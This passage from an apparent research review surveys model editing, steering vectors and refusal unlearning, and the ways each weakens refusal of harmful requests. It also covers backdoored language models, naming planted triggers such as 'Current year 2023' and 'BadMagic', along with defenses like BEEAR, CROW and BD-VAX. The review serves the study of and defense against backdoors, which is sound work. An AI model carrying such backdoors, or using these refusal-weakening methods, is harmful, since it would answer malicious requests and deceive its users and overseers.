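In the toy example, protecting the key (2, 0) means that the update can act only through the second coordinate. The new key (1, 2) has a large second coordinate, so a small weight change is enough. If the new key were (1, 0.1), making the same correction exactly would take a weight change about ten times as large as without the constraint. That larger change would also have a larger effect on any unprotected input that uses the second coordinate.

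Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on CounterFact, a collection of false facts for testing edits. After 2,000 edits, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the original in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. The model's score on prompts about related subjects, which the edits should not affect, fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT.

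The guarantee fails in practice because PK₀ is not exactly zero. As Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, point out, 100,000 keys typically leave no input direction entirely unused. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ, a measure of how strongly the keys use it, falls below 0.01. Every edit then changes the protected values a little. Liu and colleagues measure this leak as

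‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖

where V₀ = WK₀ holds the original values and Δ is now the sum of all edits so far.

The leak grows faster when the edits push in similar directions. If each of 2,000 edits moved a protected value by 0.001, the total change would be 2 if they all moved it in the same direction, but typically only about 0.04 if their directions were unrelated. Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's leak in Llama 3 8B grew over 2,000 edits and was often larger than that of MEMIT, which has no projector.

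*FedAlphaEdit* (2026) attributes the projector's imprecision to the finite sample used to build it. Facts outside the sample may lie along directions that the sampled facts barely cover. This measurement can't detect that problem as well, because the leak formula covers only K₀. A sample of encyclopedia facts is even less likely to protect the model's behaviour on harmful requests. GuardSpace instead builds its projector from harmful prompts.

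Liu and colleagues' method, BetaEdit, puts the penalty for changing K₀ back into the objective. It also recomputes the projector every 1,000 edits to cover newly inserted facts. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, made one at a time, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer in 73.2% of cases with BetaEdit and in none with AlphaEdit, which had already broken the model by 5,000 edits. Both additions were necessary in that model. In GPT-J, an older model, AlphaEdit still worked in 82.6% of cases after 10,000 edits, so the leak damages models at different rates.

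BetaEdit depends on each edit having its own subject. When Liu and colleagues instead attached the edits to the last token of the prompt, which many prompts share, the models collapsed within 2,000 edits even with earlier edits protected. They tested factual recall and general knowledge but not refusal.

### Harmless facts and harmful answers

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that a few dozen edits could already reduce a model's safety to some extent. It tested older editing methods on TruthfulQA and on ToxiGen, in which the model classifies text as toxic or not. Neither test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. Many methods even scored higher after 100 edits, which suggests that the scores are a poor guide to safety in a damaged model.

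Suresh and Hariharan (2026) looked at refusal more directly in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They confirmed AlphaEdit's main results and found that performance was stable up to 3,000 edits but deteriorated after about 5,000. Large-scale editing also weakened refusal on XSTest in models that had good abilities before editing.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *SAME*. They inserted harmless CounterFact facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used a classifier to judge the model's answers to malicious questions. The table gives the harmful-response rate, which was 12.3% before editing. NSE is another locate-then-edit method, and SAME is the paper's own method.

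| Method | 500 edits | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSE | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.1% | 13.0% | 16.4% |
| MEMIT | 12.4% | 12.4% | 12.7% | 13.3% | 14.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 12.3% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 21.0% | 17.9% |
| SAME | 12.0% | 12.0% | 12.3% | 12.6% | 12.6% |

The first thousand edits hardly affected refusal under any method. The damage then grew, and it was worst under AlphaEdit. Of the three existing methods in the table, AlphaEdit is also the only one that Liu and colleagues found to leak more than MEMIT. Protecting encyclopedia facts evidently does not protect refusal, and it may push more of the change into directions that refusal depends on.

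Wang and colleagues suggest that the drop from 21.0% to 17.9% reflects a decline in the model's general ability. Harmful answers have to be coherent, so a lower rate after heavy editing doesn't mean that refusal has recovered. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's general ability declined further. Under AlphaEdit, its rate rose from 8.0% after 500 edits to 15.6% after 3,000, and by 3,500 the model had collapsed.

### SAME: including refusal in the edit

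SAME stands for safety-aware model editing. Its central idea is a safety direction that depends on the model's current activation. To estimate it, Wang and colleagues put malicious questions to the model twice, once after an instruction that demanded an answer and once after an instruction to refuse anything harmful. They kept the questions for which the model obeyed both instructions, and recorded its activations at the last layer to be edited. This gave pairs (x_i, y_i), where x_i comes from complying and y_i from refusing. They then fitted a linear map T(x) = Ax + b that turns each x_i into y_i as closely as possible. For a new activation h, the safety direction is

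d(h) = (T(h) − h) / ‖T(h) − h‖

Unlike a difference in means, which gives every activation the same direction, d(h) can vary from one prompt to another. T explained over 99.9% of the variance in y_i on held-out pairs, but this is weaker support than it seems because both activations in a pair come from the same question. They may be similar to begin with, so even a map that changed little could score well. A better measure would be how accurately T predicts the difference between the two activations.

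SAME applies safety constraints at both stages of an edit. When it searches for the new value, it looks for a change Δh to the activation that maximises

log P(new object) + α(Δhᵀd)

so that, of the changes that would insert the fact, it favours those that point towards refusal. When it computes the weight change, it uses a projector built from 20,000 Wikipedia samples and from malicious questions that the original model answers safely. At the last edited layer, it also rewards weight changes whose output points along d. The projector is a null-space constraint, as in GuardSpace, while the terms with d are preferences that the method can trade against inserting the fact.

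SAME offers little gain when the edited facts are harmless. After 1,000 edits to Llama, its harmful-response rate was 0.4 percentage points below MEMIT's and 2 points below AlphaEdit's. In Qwen3-4B, MEMIT's rate was slightly lower than SAME's, at 8.7% against 9.0%. SAME's advantage becomes clear only after about 2,000 edits, when its rate in Llama was 8.4 points below AlphaEdit's but still only 0.7 points below MEMIT's.

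Mixed edits gave a much harder test. Wang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in which a share of the "facts" were malicious questions paired with affirmative answers, and the rest came from CounterFact. These are the harmful-response rates:

| Model | Method | No malicious edits | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 12.4% | 25.9% | 32.6% | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 14.0% | 45.0% | 39.1% | 54.1% | 61.1% |
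| Llama-3-8B | SAME | 12.0% | 21.1% | 23.4% | 31.7% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | MEMIT | 8.7% | 10.9% | 14.3% | 21.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | AlphaEdit | 9.6% | 23.6% | 45.3% | 53.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | SAME | 9.0% | 10.4% | 8.3% | 10.6% | 16.7% |

SAME kept Qwen close to its original rate until half of the edits were malicious. It reduced the damage in Llama, but 50 malicious edits among 1,000 still raised the rate from 12.0% to 21.1%. AlphaEdit's lower figure for Qwen with 50% malicious edits is another false recovery, because Qwen's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen to 0.35 and it tended to give vague replies that counted as safe.

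Wang and colleagues also tested SAME without the safety direction but with the projector. With 20% malicious edits, Llama's rate was 42.0%, compared with 31.7% for the full method and 54.1% for AlphaEdit. Using the direction at only one of the two stages gave 39.4% or 43.7%, depending on the stage, so most of its benefit in Llama came from using it at both. In Qwen, the rate without the direction was 13.3%, close to the full method's 10.6% and far below AlphaEdit's 53.6%. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from including harmful questions among the inputs that the edit must not affect.

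SAME adds a modest amount of computing time. For Qwen3-4B, preparation took about 39 minutes on one GPU, and 100 edits then took almost exactly as long as with AlphaEdit. In Llama, the safety direction also made edits carry over less well to rephrased questions, with success falling from 94.2% to 89.8% in the test with 20% malicious edits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SAME may not stop someone from inserting false information that looks harmless, such as wrong medical advice, because nothing in it resembles a malicious request.

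### Steering towards other traits

With a steering vector v, the residual stream h becomes

h′ = h + m v

where m sets the strength and sign. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. Some of the other traits were less innocent, including opposition to LGBTQ rights, but none was explicitly about refusal. They computed each vector as a difference in means between prompts that were identical except for the letter of the chosen answer. They then steered six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench.

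On plain requests, steering usually changed the harmful-response rate by less than 15 percentage points. Li and colleagues highlight a much larger effect from steering Qwen2.5-14B towards self-awareness, which raised the rate from 4% to 42%. A trait's meaning did not reliably predict its effect. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally increased harmful answers, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems reduced them.

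A steering vector's overlap with refusal was a better predictor of its effect on harmful answers. Li and colleagues measured this overlap as the cosine similarity between each vector and the refusal direction r, which they estimated by Arditi and colleagues' method. Vectors pointing away from r tended to increase harmful answers, and vectors pointing towards it tended to reduce them. The pattern was clearest when the researchers combined steering with a simple jailbreak template. In that setting, cosine similarity accounted for 85–91% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B.

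The overlap also affected how often the Qwen models refused harmless requests. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights, which has a positive overlap with r, sharply increased these refusals, while steering towards self-awareness reduced them.

To test whether the overlap was the cause, Li and colleagues projected r out of each vector before steering. On plain harmful requests, this reduced the average absolute change by 16–25% in five models and by 6% in Qwen2.5-3B. That average had been only 1.5 to 4.2 points, but the reduction was similar with jailbreak templates, where the changes were mostly larger.

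Overlap with r predicted most of the variation between vectors, but removing it eliminated only about a fifth of the effect. Li and colleagues propose that vectors that oppose r also tend to oppose other refusal directions. Similarity with r would then predict the total effect while causing only part of it. The paper also suggests that later layers may rebuild the refusal component after its removal. An output-side constraint that protects only r likewise removes the overlap with r from a weight edit, so most of the damage could remain.

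In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied steering that a developer might use to make a product more helpful. They built one vector from 100 ordinary Alpaca instructions to make models more compliant, and another to make them answer in JSON. They then gave the steered models 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, without any jailbreak.

Compliance steering raised the harmful-response rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 2% to 38.5%. It also reduced refusals of harmless Alpaca prompts from 2% to 0%, but with so few refusals to begin with, there was little to gain. A vector that separates complying from refusing can be expected to weaken refusal, even if all the instructions used to build it are harmless. The JSON vector's effect is more surprising because that vector concerns only the format of the answer, yet it raised the harmful-response rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat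 from 0% to 11.5% while increasing the share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74%.

Xiong and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence for how this happens. First, both vectors changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal would normally begin. A JSON answer opens with a bracket instead of an apology, and the opening tends to shape the rest. Second, the steered activations for harmful prompts appeared to move towards those for harmless ones, with about 60% crossing the boundary in a two-dimensional map. Such maps distort distances, and Xiong and colleagues treat theirs as an illustration. They did not measure the vectors' overlap with a refusal direction.

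As a possible remedy, they built the compliance vector from a mix of 50 harmless instructions with compliant answers and 50 harmful ones with refusals. Llama-3-8B's harmful-response rate was 5% with this mixed vector, compared with 36% with the original compliance vector and 4% without steering in the same experiment. The model refused 1% of harmless prompts with the mixed vector, 0% with the original and 2% without steering. On a test of 100 prompts, the mixed vector's result differs from each of the others by one refusal, which is too few to show whether it still makes the model more compliant or has very little effect.

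### Unlearning refusal in one domain

Sometimes a developer wants less refusal, but only on certain subjects. A security company might need a model that discusses cyberattacks, for example, while still refusing everything else it refused before. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether training can make such a narrow change. They collected a model's own refusals in one domain and trained it to make them less likely, without showing it any harmful answers. Their loss, negative preference optimisation, is equivalent to

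L = (2/β) · average of log(1 + ρ^β)

where ρ is the probability of the old refusal under the new model divided by its probability under the original, and β is a positive constant. The loss approaches zero as ρ does, so training pushes less and less on refusals that have already become unlikely.

Mushtaq and colleagues applied this to Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Unlearning cybersecurity refusals in Mistral cut them from 67% to 6%, but refusals of requests involving physical danger also fell, from 94% to 64%. The effect on most other domains was small, and the spread was weaker in Qwen. Unlearning refusals about physical safety did far more damage. The table shows refusal rates before unlearning, after it, and after a second version of the training designed to contain the spread. For bias and toxicity, the figures are the share of answers that a judge model found neither biased nor toxic.

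| Domain | Mistral: original | Unlearned | With retained data | Qwen: original | Unlearned | With retained data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical safety (target) | 94.0% | 36.6% | 40.9% | 98.0% | 18.3% | 16.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 10.0% | 69.5% | 93.0% | 13.0% | 55.0% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 39.5% | 56.5% | 100% | 62.0% | 70.0% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 96.5% | 94.0% | 100% | 71.0% | 83.0% |
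| Sensitive content | 22.8% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 7.0% | 12.3% |
| Medical and legal | 45.8% | 16.7% | 26.0% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| Privacy | 28.0% | 9.5% | 18.0% | 32.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

In Mistral, the refusal rate for cybersecurity requests fell by 57 percentage points, as much as in the target domain. MMLU accuracy fell by about one point in Mistral and hardly at all in Qwen, so a test of general ability would not have revealed the drop in refusals.

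The second version added ordinary training on retained data, which consisted of refusals from the other domains and harmless Alpaca examples. It fully restored cybersecurity refusals in Mistral but only about half of those lost in Qwen. Elsewhere the recovery was mostly partial, and privacy refusals in Qwen didn't recover at all. The models still refused much less in the target domain, as intended.

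To see why the damage spread, Mushtaq and colleagues computed a vector for each target domain in the original Mistral model and compared it with activations on prompts from the other domains. At an early layer, the cybersecurity vector was most similar to activations on prompts about physical safety, while the physical safety vector overlapped broadly with activations from all the domains. This matches the pattern of damage, but two unlearned domains are too few to show that such overlaps can predict where refusal will weaken.

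The result matters most for targeted refusal backdoors. Training a model to stop refusing harmless requests that contain the trigger is a form of narrow refusal unlearning, so it could also weaken refusals the owner wants to keep. The retained data would then need to include harmful requests from many domains, because recovery in Mistral and Qwen varied so much between domains.

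## 2024–2026: removing backdoors by further training

Most methods for removing a backdoor from a language model's weights train the model further. They differ in what the owner must know about the backdoor and in which behaviour the extra training rewards. Their developers have mostly measured attack success and general ability, which are weak evidence of whether the repaired model still refuses harmful requests.

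### Clean fine-tuning

The simplest defence is to fine-tune the suspect model on ordinary prompts with good answers. The owner doesn't need to know the trigger, or even whether there is a backdoor. But none of these prompts contains the trigger, so clean fine-tuning minimises only L_clean, the part of the attacker's loss that is already low. The backdoor therefore disappears only if it depends on weights that the training happens to change.

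In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) show how much the results of clean fine-tuning vary. They planted backdoors in three models fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using a word, a sentence or a paragraph as the trigger. The table gives attack success rates before and after clean fine-tuning.

| Trigger | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
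| Word | 90.2% to 1.6% | 88.4% to 78.6% | 98.0% to 86.0% |
| Sentence | 96.6% to 22.8% | 100% to 100% | 100% to 84.7% |
| Paragraph | 100% to 100% | 94.5% to 92.3% | 100% to 98.0% |

Accuracy on clean reviews was at least 90.5% in all nine cases after the training, so it could not be used to tell which backdoors had survived. Clean fine-tuning can even strengthen a backdoor. In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat model on 100 clean examples, and the attack success rate of its targeted refusal backdoor rose from 94.5% to 98.5%.

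### Overwriting a known trigger

An owner who knows the trigger can put it into the training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, call this overwrite supervised fine-tuning. They insert the trigger into ordinary prompts and train the model to give the ordinary answers:

L = −Σ log P(y_i | x_i with the trigger)

The alternative is to train the model to make the attacker's response less likely, without giving it a replacement. In the data Li and colleagues constructed, that response is the attacker's phrase followed by a normal answer, so this training would also make the normal answer less likely.

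Li and colleagues tested overwriting on Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 4B, after fine-tuning both models on instruction data in which 5% of examples paired the trigger "Current year 2023" with the response "You are stupid". Clean fine-tuning on 10,000 examples left attack success rates of 94.9–99.9%, and direct preference optimisation left 99.8–100%. Overwriting reduced them to between 0% and 0.02% and changed accuracy on MMLU by less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues judged the repaired models by attack success and by accuracy on MMLU and ARC, a test of science questions, none of which measures refusal of harmful requests.

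They also adapted the method to unknown triggers. With the model's weights frozen, they train a short sequence of input vectors, the "parrot prompt", to bring out the attacker's response. They then overwrite the parrot prompt as if it were the trigger. This requires having seen at least part of the attacker's response, but the first token was enough to lower attack success to 0.13% or less. However, overwriting the parrot prompt lowered accuracy on the harder ARC questions by up to 6.8 points, compared with at most 1.9 points when the trigger was known.

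### BEEAR: training against a simulated trigger

In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) remove backdoors without knowing the trigger or the attacker's intended response. They compared activations with and without triggers at the ninth of 32 layers in several backdoored models. Within each model, the trigger moved activations in roughly the same direction each time. Adding a vector to the activations can therefore imitate a trigger whose wording is unknown.

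The method alternates between two steps. The first keeps the weights fixed and searches for a perturbation δ, shared by all harmful prompts x, that makes the model start its answer with "Sure" instead of refusing. It minimises

average of [L(x, δ; "Sure") − L(x, δ; refusal)]

where L is the model's loss on the stated answer. The second step keeps δ fixed and changes the weights to minimise

average of L(x, δ; refusal) + average of L(p; good answer)

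where p is an ordinary prompt. The owner only has to define wanted and unwanted behaviour. Zeng and colleagues used 400 harmful prompts, with the model's own untriggered refusals as the wanted answers, and 300 ordinary conversations.

Eight backdoored models were tested. Seven were given 120 further harmful prompts from the same collection, and answers without a refusal phrase were counted. The eighth was given 17 programming tasks instead, because it wrote insecure code when triggered.

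| How the backdoor was planted | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (5 models) | 82.5–90.8% to 0–9.2% | 0–2.5% to 0% |
| Poisoned human feedback (2 models) | 95.0–99.2% to 0.8–2.5% | 1.7–3.3% to 0% |
| Insecure code (1 model) | 8 of 17 to 0 of 17 | 1 of 17 to 0 of 17 |

Zeng and colleagues measured refusal without the trigger, and it did not weaken. This is expected because the loss directly rewards refusing. A perturbation that turns refusals into "Sure" probably points away from the model's refusal directions, so the model learns to refuse even when those directions are suppressed.

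The tests provide less evidence about whether the models also refuse harmless requests more often. Helpfulness scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks graded by another model, rose in all eight cases. But Zeng and colleagues stopped training when this score stabilised, so it isn't an independent check.

BEEAR also depends on the owner's definition of unwanted behaviour covering what the backdoor does. Zeng and colleagues expect it to work less well if, for example, the backdoor inserts particular web addresses. If the backdoor instead makes the model refuse harmless prompts (targeted refusal), the owner would have to train the model to answer them despite a perturbation towards refusing, which could weaken its refusal of harmful ones.

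### CROW: penalising abrupt changes between layers

Min and colleagues target an internal sign of backdoors instead of any particular behaviour. In a backdoored Llama-2-7B, they found that the residual stream changed direction unusually sharply between some early and middle layers, while a clean model showed little disruption. They measure this with a consistency loss:

L_cons = average over layers and tokens of [1 − cos(h_ℓ, h_(ℓ−1))]

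Since the trigger is unknown, their method, CROW, disturbs the input embeddings by a small step chosen to increase L_cons. It then trains on 100 clean examples to minimise

L_total = L_LM + α · L_cons(disturbed input)

where L_LM is the ordinary language modelling loss and α sets the strength of the penalty. The training took less than four minutes on one GPU.

L_cons is meant to stop a small change in the input from growing as it passes through the model. If every layer enlarged the change by 10%, it would grow about 21-fold over 32 layers. Min and colleagues argue that keeping consecutive layers similar holds the growth factor per layer near 1. This does not strictly follow, because L_cons limits how much a layer changes the residual stream on the training inputs, and a layer that changes it little can still react strongly to a small difference in input.

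Min and colleagues tested six attacks on Llama 2, Code Llama and Mistral models. In Llama-2-7B, the average attack success rate for sentiment backdoors fell from 33.2% to 0.5%, while clean fine-tuning reduced it to 10.2%. One targeted refusal backdoor was harder to remove. Its success rate fell from 94.5% to 19.6%, and dropped below 3% only with a higher α. An owner who doesn't know what the backdoor does wouldn't know to raise α.

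Their main measures were attack success and MT-Bench. They also explored CROW as a defence against jailbreaks, but the main results do not include how often the repaired models answer plain harmful requests. There are two reasons to check this. First, the penalty applies to any change of direction. If the stream moves from (10, 0) to (10, 5), the loss is about 0.11 whether the second coordinate carries a backdoor or a refusal. Second, CROW's learning rate was five times the one Min and colleagues used to plant the backdoors, and Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates generally weakened safety further.

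### BD-VAX: planting backdoors to find the weights they use

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, first investigated which weights store a backdoor by planting one in Llama-2-7B-Chat and reversing parts of the resulting weight change. Reversing all the changes to MLP blocks removed the backdoor, but reversing all the changes to attention blocks did not. The backdoor also survived when they reversed the MLP changes in fewer than 12 consecutive blocks, and even when they shuffled those changes between blocks. Li and Kim conclude that many MLP blocks redundantly store the link between trigger and response, while attention mainly amplifies the trigger's signal.

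Other work gives attention a larger role. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that disabling about 3% of attention heads can be enough to suppress a backdoor. The two results may be compatible, because a head restored to its original state may still pass on information about the trigger, while a disabled head passes on nothing.

Li and Kim's method, BD-VAX, borrows its logic from vaccination. The owner makes several copies of the suspect model and plants a different backdoor in each, such as the trigger "PurpleWolf" with the response "You are garbage!". Each copy has a twin trained only on the same clean data. Subtracting the twin's weights gives

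Δ_i = θ_i(backdoored) − θ_i(clean)

Both twins start from the suspect model, so the subtraction cancels its original weights and much of the effect of clean training. The remaining difference comes mainly from planting the new backdoor. Components that change strongly across many pairs form a "backdoor signature". The owner removes or resets these components in the suspect model, then briefly fine-tunes it on clean data to restore fluency. The method needs no trigger or clean reference model, but it assumes that the unknown backdoor uses the same components as the planted ones.

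Li and Kim tested BD-VAX against sentiment, targeted refusal and code injection backdoors in chat and coding models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They report that it consistently removed the backdoors and preserved the models' ability to generate text. Their stated goals are to break the link between trigger and response and to keep the model useful on harmless prompts. Neither goal covers refusal of harmful requests, although they expect the final fine-tuning to restore "alignment" as well as fluency.

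That expectation needs testing because the intervention is broad. Li and Kim select the top 35% of MLP channels (the coordinates of an MLP block's intermediate vector), according to Kim and colleagues, who later used BD-VAX as a baseline. Wei and colleagues removed nearly all refusals from a Llama 2 model by zeroing less than 3% of its weights, so a selection as large as BD-VAX's could easily include weights that refusal depends on.

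### When unlearning one backdoor suppresses another

Lin and colleagues planted two known backdoors in a model that already had an unknown one, and added a loss that made the known backdoors' last-layer activations more similar. The unknown backdoor's activations then clustered with theirs. When Lin and colleagues trained the model to respond normally to the known triggers, the unknown trigger largely stopped working too. Average attack success rates fell to between 2.9% and 5.9% across three models, compared with 41–90% after clean fine-tuning. They measured attack success, accuracy on the fine-tuning task and MMLU.

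In June 2026, Bouger and colleagues reported that removing one backdoor can suppress others without a clustering loss. They used six base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, each with up to eight backdoors. Two of the backdoors produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The others switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, or changed it to upper or lower case. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on ordinary web texts, inserting the trigger into 1% of them and keeping the original continuations. This method applies overwriting to raw text instead of instructions. Training used about 84 million tokens in total.

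In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German trigger or either letter-case trigger also suppressed the French one, but unlearning the "BOB" trigger left it almost intact. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers had no effect on the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result. In Gaperon, whose language backdoors date from pretraining, removing a backdoor added later could weaken the older ones.

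To explain which backdoors fall together, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each removal shifted the activations of every attention head and MLP block on prompts containing a given trigger. They then compared these shifts with the ones produced by removing that trigger's own backdoor:

distance = Σ over components of |shift from the other removal − shift from its own removal|

The remaining attack success was lower when the distance was smaller, with average rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. These figures combine many steps from the same training runs, so they partly reflect both quantities falling as a removal succeeds. Calculating the distance requires the backdoor's trigger, so an owner can't use it to predict whether an unknown backdoor will disappear.

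The finding has other limits. All eight triggers were sequences of three rare words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore this pattern. Removing other backdoors mostly left the fixed-sentence ones intact. An attacker could design a backdoor whose activation shifts differ from those of common removals. The researchers checked general ability on HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and MMLU, but they used base models, which have no safety training to preserve, so the experiment can't show how this kind of unlearning affects refusal in a chat model.

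### Recovering the trigger

Overwriting and direct edits to a backdoor direction both work best with the actual trigger, so they depend on finding it first. One approach is to search for tokens that bring out bad behaviour. Zeng and colleagues compared BEEAR with a defence that optimised a 12-token suffix to do this and trained the model against it. When the real trigger was also a 12-token suffix, the defence lowered attack success from 90.8% to 6.6%. When the trigger was a prefix, attack success fell only from 90.0% to 79.2%. Each run of the defence took more than 20 hours, compared with about six minutes for BEEAR. Even a successful search may find a different string with the same effect as the attacker's trigger.

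Kim and colleagues point to another approach, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so the owner first prompts the model in ways that lead it to reproduce fragments of this data, some of which may contain the trigger. The owner then searches the fragments for phrases that cause the distinctive attention patterns and output probabilities of an active backdoor. The owner has to run the model but not train it, and doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's response beforehand.

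The recovered trigger has to be accurate enough for the later removal, because the full trigger might still work if an owner overwrites only a fragment of it. Recovery from memorised text is also likely to be harder when the trigger is a topic or a writing style, since no single phrase identifies it.

### Why the effect on refusal is hard to predict

A single training step shows why removing a backdoor this way can either weaken or strengthen refusal. The step changes the weights by −ηg, where g is the gradient of the training loss and η is the learning rate. Let L_ref be a loss that is high when the model is unlikely to refuse harmful requests, and let g_ref be its gradient. For a small step,

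change in L_ref ≈ −η g_refᵀ g

L_ref falls and refusal becomes stronger if the two gradients point in similar directions, while refusal becomes weaker if they point in opposite directions. The training data determine g, and both gradients depend on the model's current weights. The losses for clean fine-tuning, overwriting and CROW do not control their dot product, but BEEAR is an exception because its loss includes refusals of harmful requests.

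In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the effect of clean fine-tuning on refusal depended on the starting model. They trained six backdoored versions of Gemma-3-4B-IT on the same 100 Alpaca examples. The harmful-response rate on untriggered prompts fell from 64.3% to 42.1% in one version with an insult backdoor, but rose from 6.8% to 14.6% in one with a targeted refusal backdoor. The four versions with insult or code injection backdoors started between 23% and 64%, but all ended between 35% and 42%. The Alpaca examples seem to have brought these four closer to the same level of refusal, whether they started above or below it. The two targeted refusal versions ended much lower, at 9.4% and 14.6%, perhaps because the data used to plant their backdoors had included refusals of harmful requests.

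A small change to the training data can matter just as much. In the targeted refusal version triggered by "Current year: 2024", the harmful-response rate rose from 4.4% to 9.4% after clean fine-tuning, but to 23.2% after overwriting. The two methods used the same prompts, answers and training settings, except that overwriting added the trigger to each prompt. This taught the model to answer prompts it had previously refused, and the loss of refusal evidently spread to harmful requests, much as refusal unlearning spread between domains in Mushtaq and colleagues' tests. Some of the increase may also come from losing refusals that the backdoor had caused.

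## October 2026: removing a backdoor direction while protecting refusal

In models with the insult backdoor triggered by "BadMagic", the backdoor direction overlaps with refusal, but comparing it with a single refusal direction misses most of the overlap. Kim and colleagues measured the overlap as cosine similarity at each layer and averaged it over the layers they later edited. The average was 0.11 in Gemma-3-4B-IT and 0.29 in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with one refusal direction, and 0.40 and 0.59 with a four-dimensional refusal subspace. Their method, NEEDLE, removes the backdoor direction from the weights while trying to keep the model's activations in this subspace unchanged.

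With b as a unit vector along the backdoor direction and the refusal subspace's basis vectors as the columns of R, as before, the overlap is

c = ‖Rᵀb‖

The overlap is the highest cosine similarity between b and any direction in the subspace. Its square is the share of b's squared length that lies in the subspace, so an overlap of 0.40 means 16%, and 0.59 means 35%. Adding dimensions can never lower the overlap, but chance explains little of the increase. In a space of 2,500 dimensions, about the width of both models' residual streams, a random vector typically has an overlap of 0.02 with one direction and 0.04 with a subspace spanned by four.

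The overlap varies greatly between backdoors. The table also includes a targeted refusal backdoor and a code injection backdoor, which makes the model insert a secret key into the code it writes.

| Backdoor | Gemma: one direction | Gemma: four | Qwen: one direction | Qwen: four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Code injection | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Targeted refusal | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

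Kim and colleagues chose a four-dimensional subspace before their later experiments. Increasing it to ten dimensions raised the overlap by only another 0.03 to 0.11, so a larger subspace would cover little more of the backdoor direction, though it might cover more of refusal.

In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models, some with an "anti-refusal" backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. In most of the models they examined, the refusal direction was nearly the same length with a backdoor as without one. They also searched for the trigger by optimising a suffix to rotate the refusal direction, which found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. They conclude that the backdoor and the model's own anti-refusal direction seem unrelated.

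These findings are compatible with the overlap Kim and colleagues measured. The length of the refusal direction depends on how far apart two groups of prompts lie, and a backdoor can leave that distance unchanged even if its trigger pushes activations partly along the same direction. Kim and colleagues also tested different backdoors, none of which unlocks harmful answers.

### Testing the refusal subspace

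The overlap matters for safety only if the four directions affect refusal. To test whether they do, Kim and colleagues changed the activations at one middle layer of each model that had the insult backdoor. They added the main refusal direction, r, while the model responded to 128 harmful requests that it had previously answered. They then removed directions while it responded to 128 others that it had previously refused. A classifier called WildGuard judged whether each response was a refusal.

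Any large change to the activations might stop a model from refusing, so the researchers ran three controls for each test. Each control changed the activation by the same amount as the test did, but along a random direction perpendicular to the refusal subspace. The table gives the refusal rates, with the range across the three controls.

| Change to activations | Gemma | Gemma controls | Qwen | Qwen controls |
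|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (previously answered) | 1.6% | – | 0.8% | – |
| Add r | 34.4% | 5.5–9.4% | 38.3% | 3.9–7.8% |
| None (previously refused) | 95.3% | – | 96.1% | – |
| Remove r | 48.4% | 72.7–92.2% | 69.5% | 82.8–86.7% |
| Remove the other three directions | 26.6% | 64.1–74.2% | 59.4% | 74.2–83.6% |
| Remove all four | 18.0% | 56.3–81.3% | 43.8% | 72.7–81.3% |

Each removal reduced refusal more than any of its controls did. In Gemma, removing r left the refusal rate 35 percentage points below the control average, and removing all four directions left it 52 points below. In Qwen, the gaps were 15 and 34 points. The three extra directions therefore matter for refusal too.

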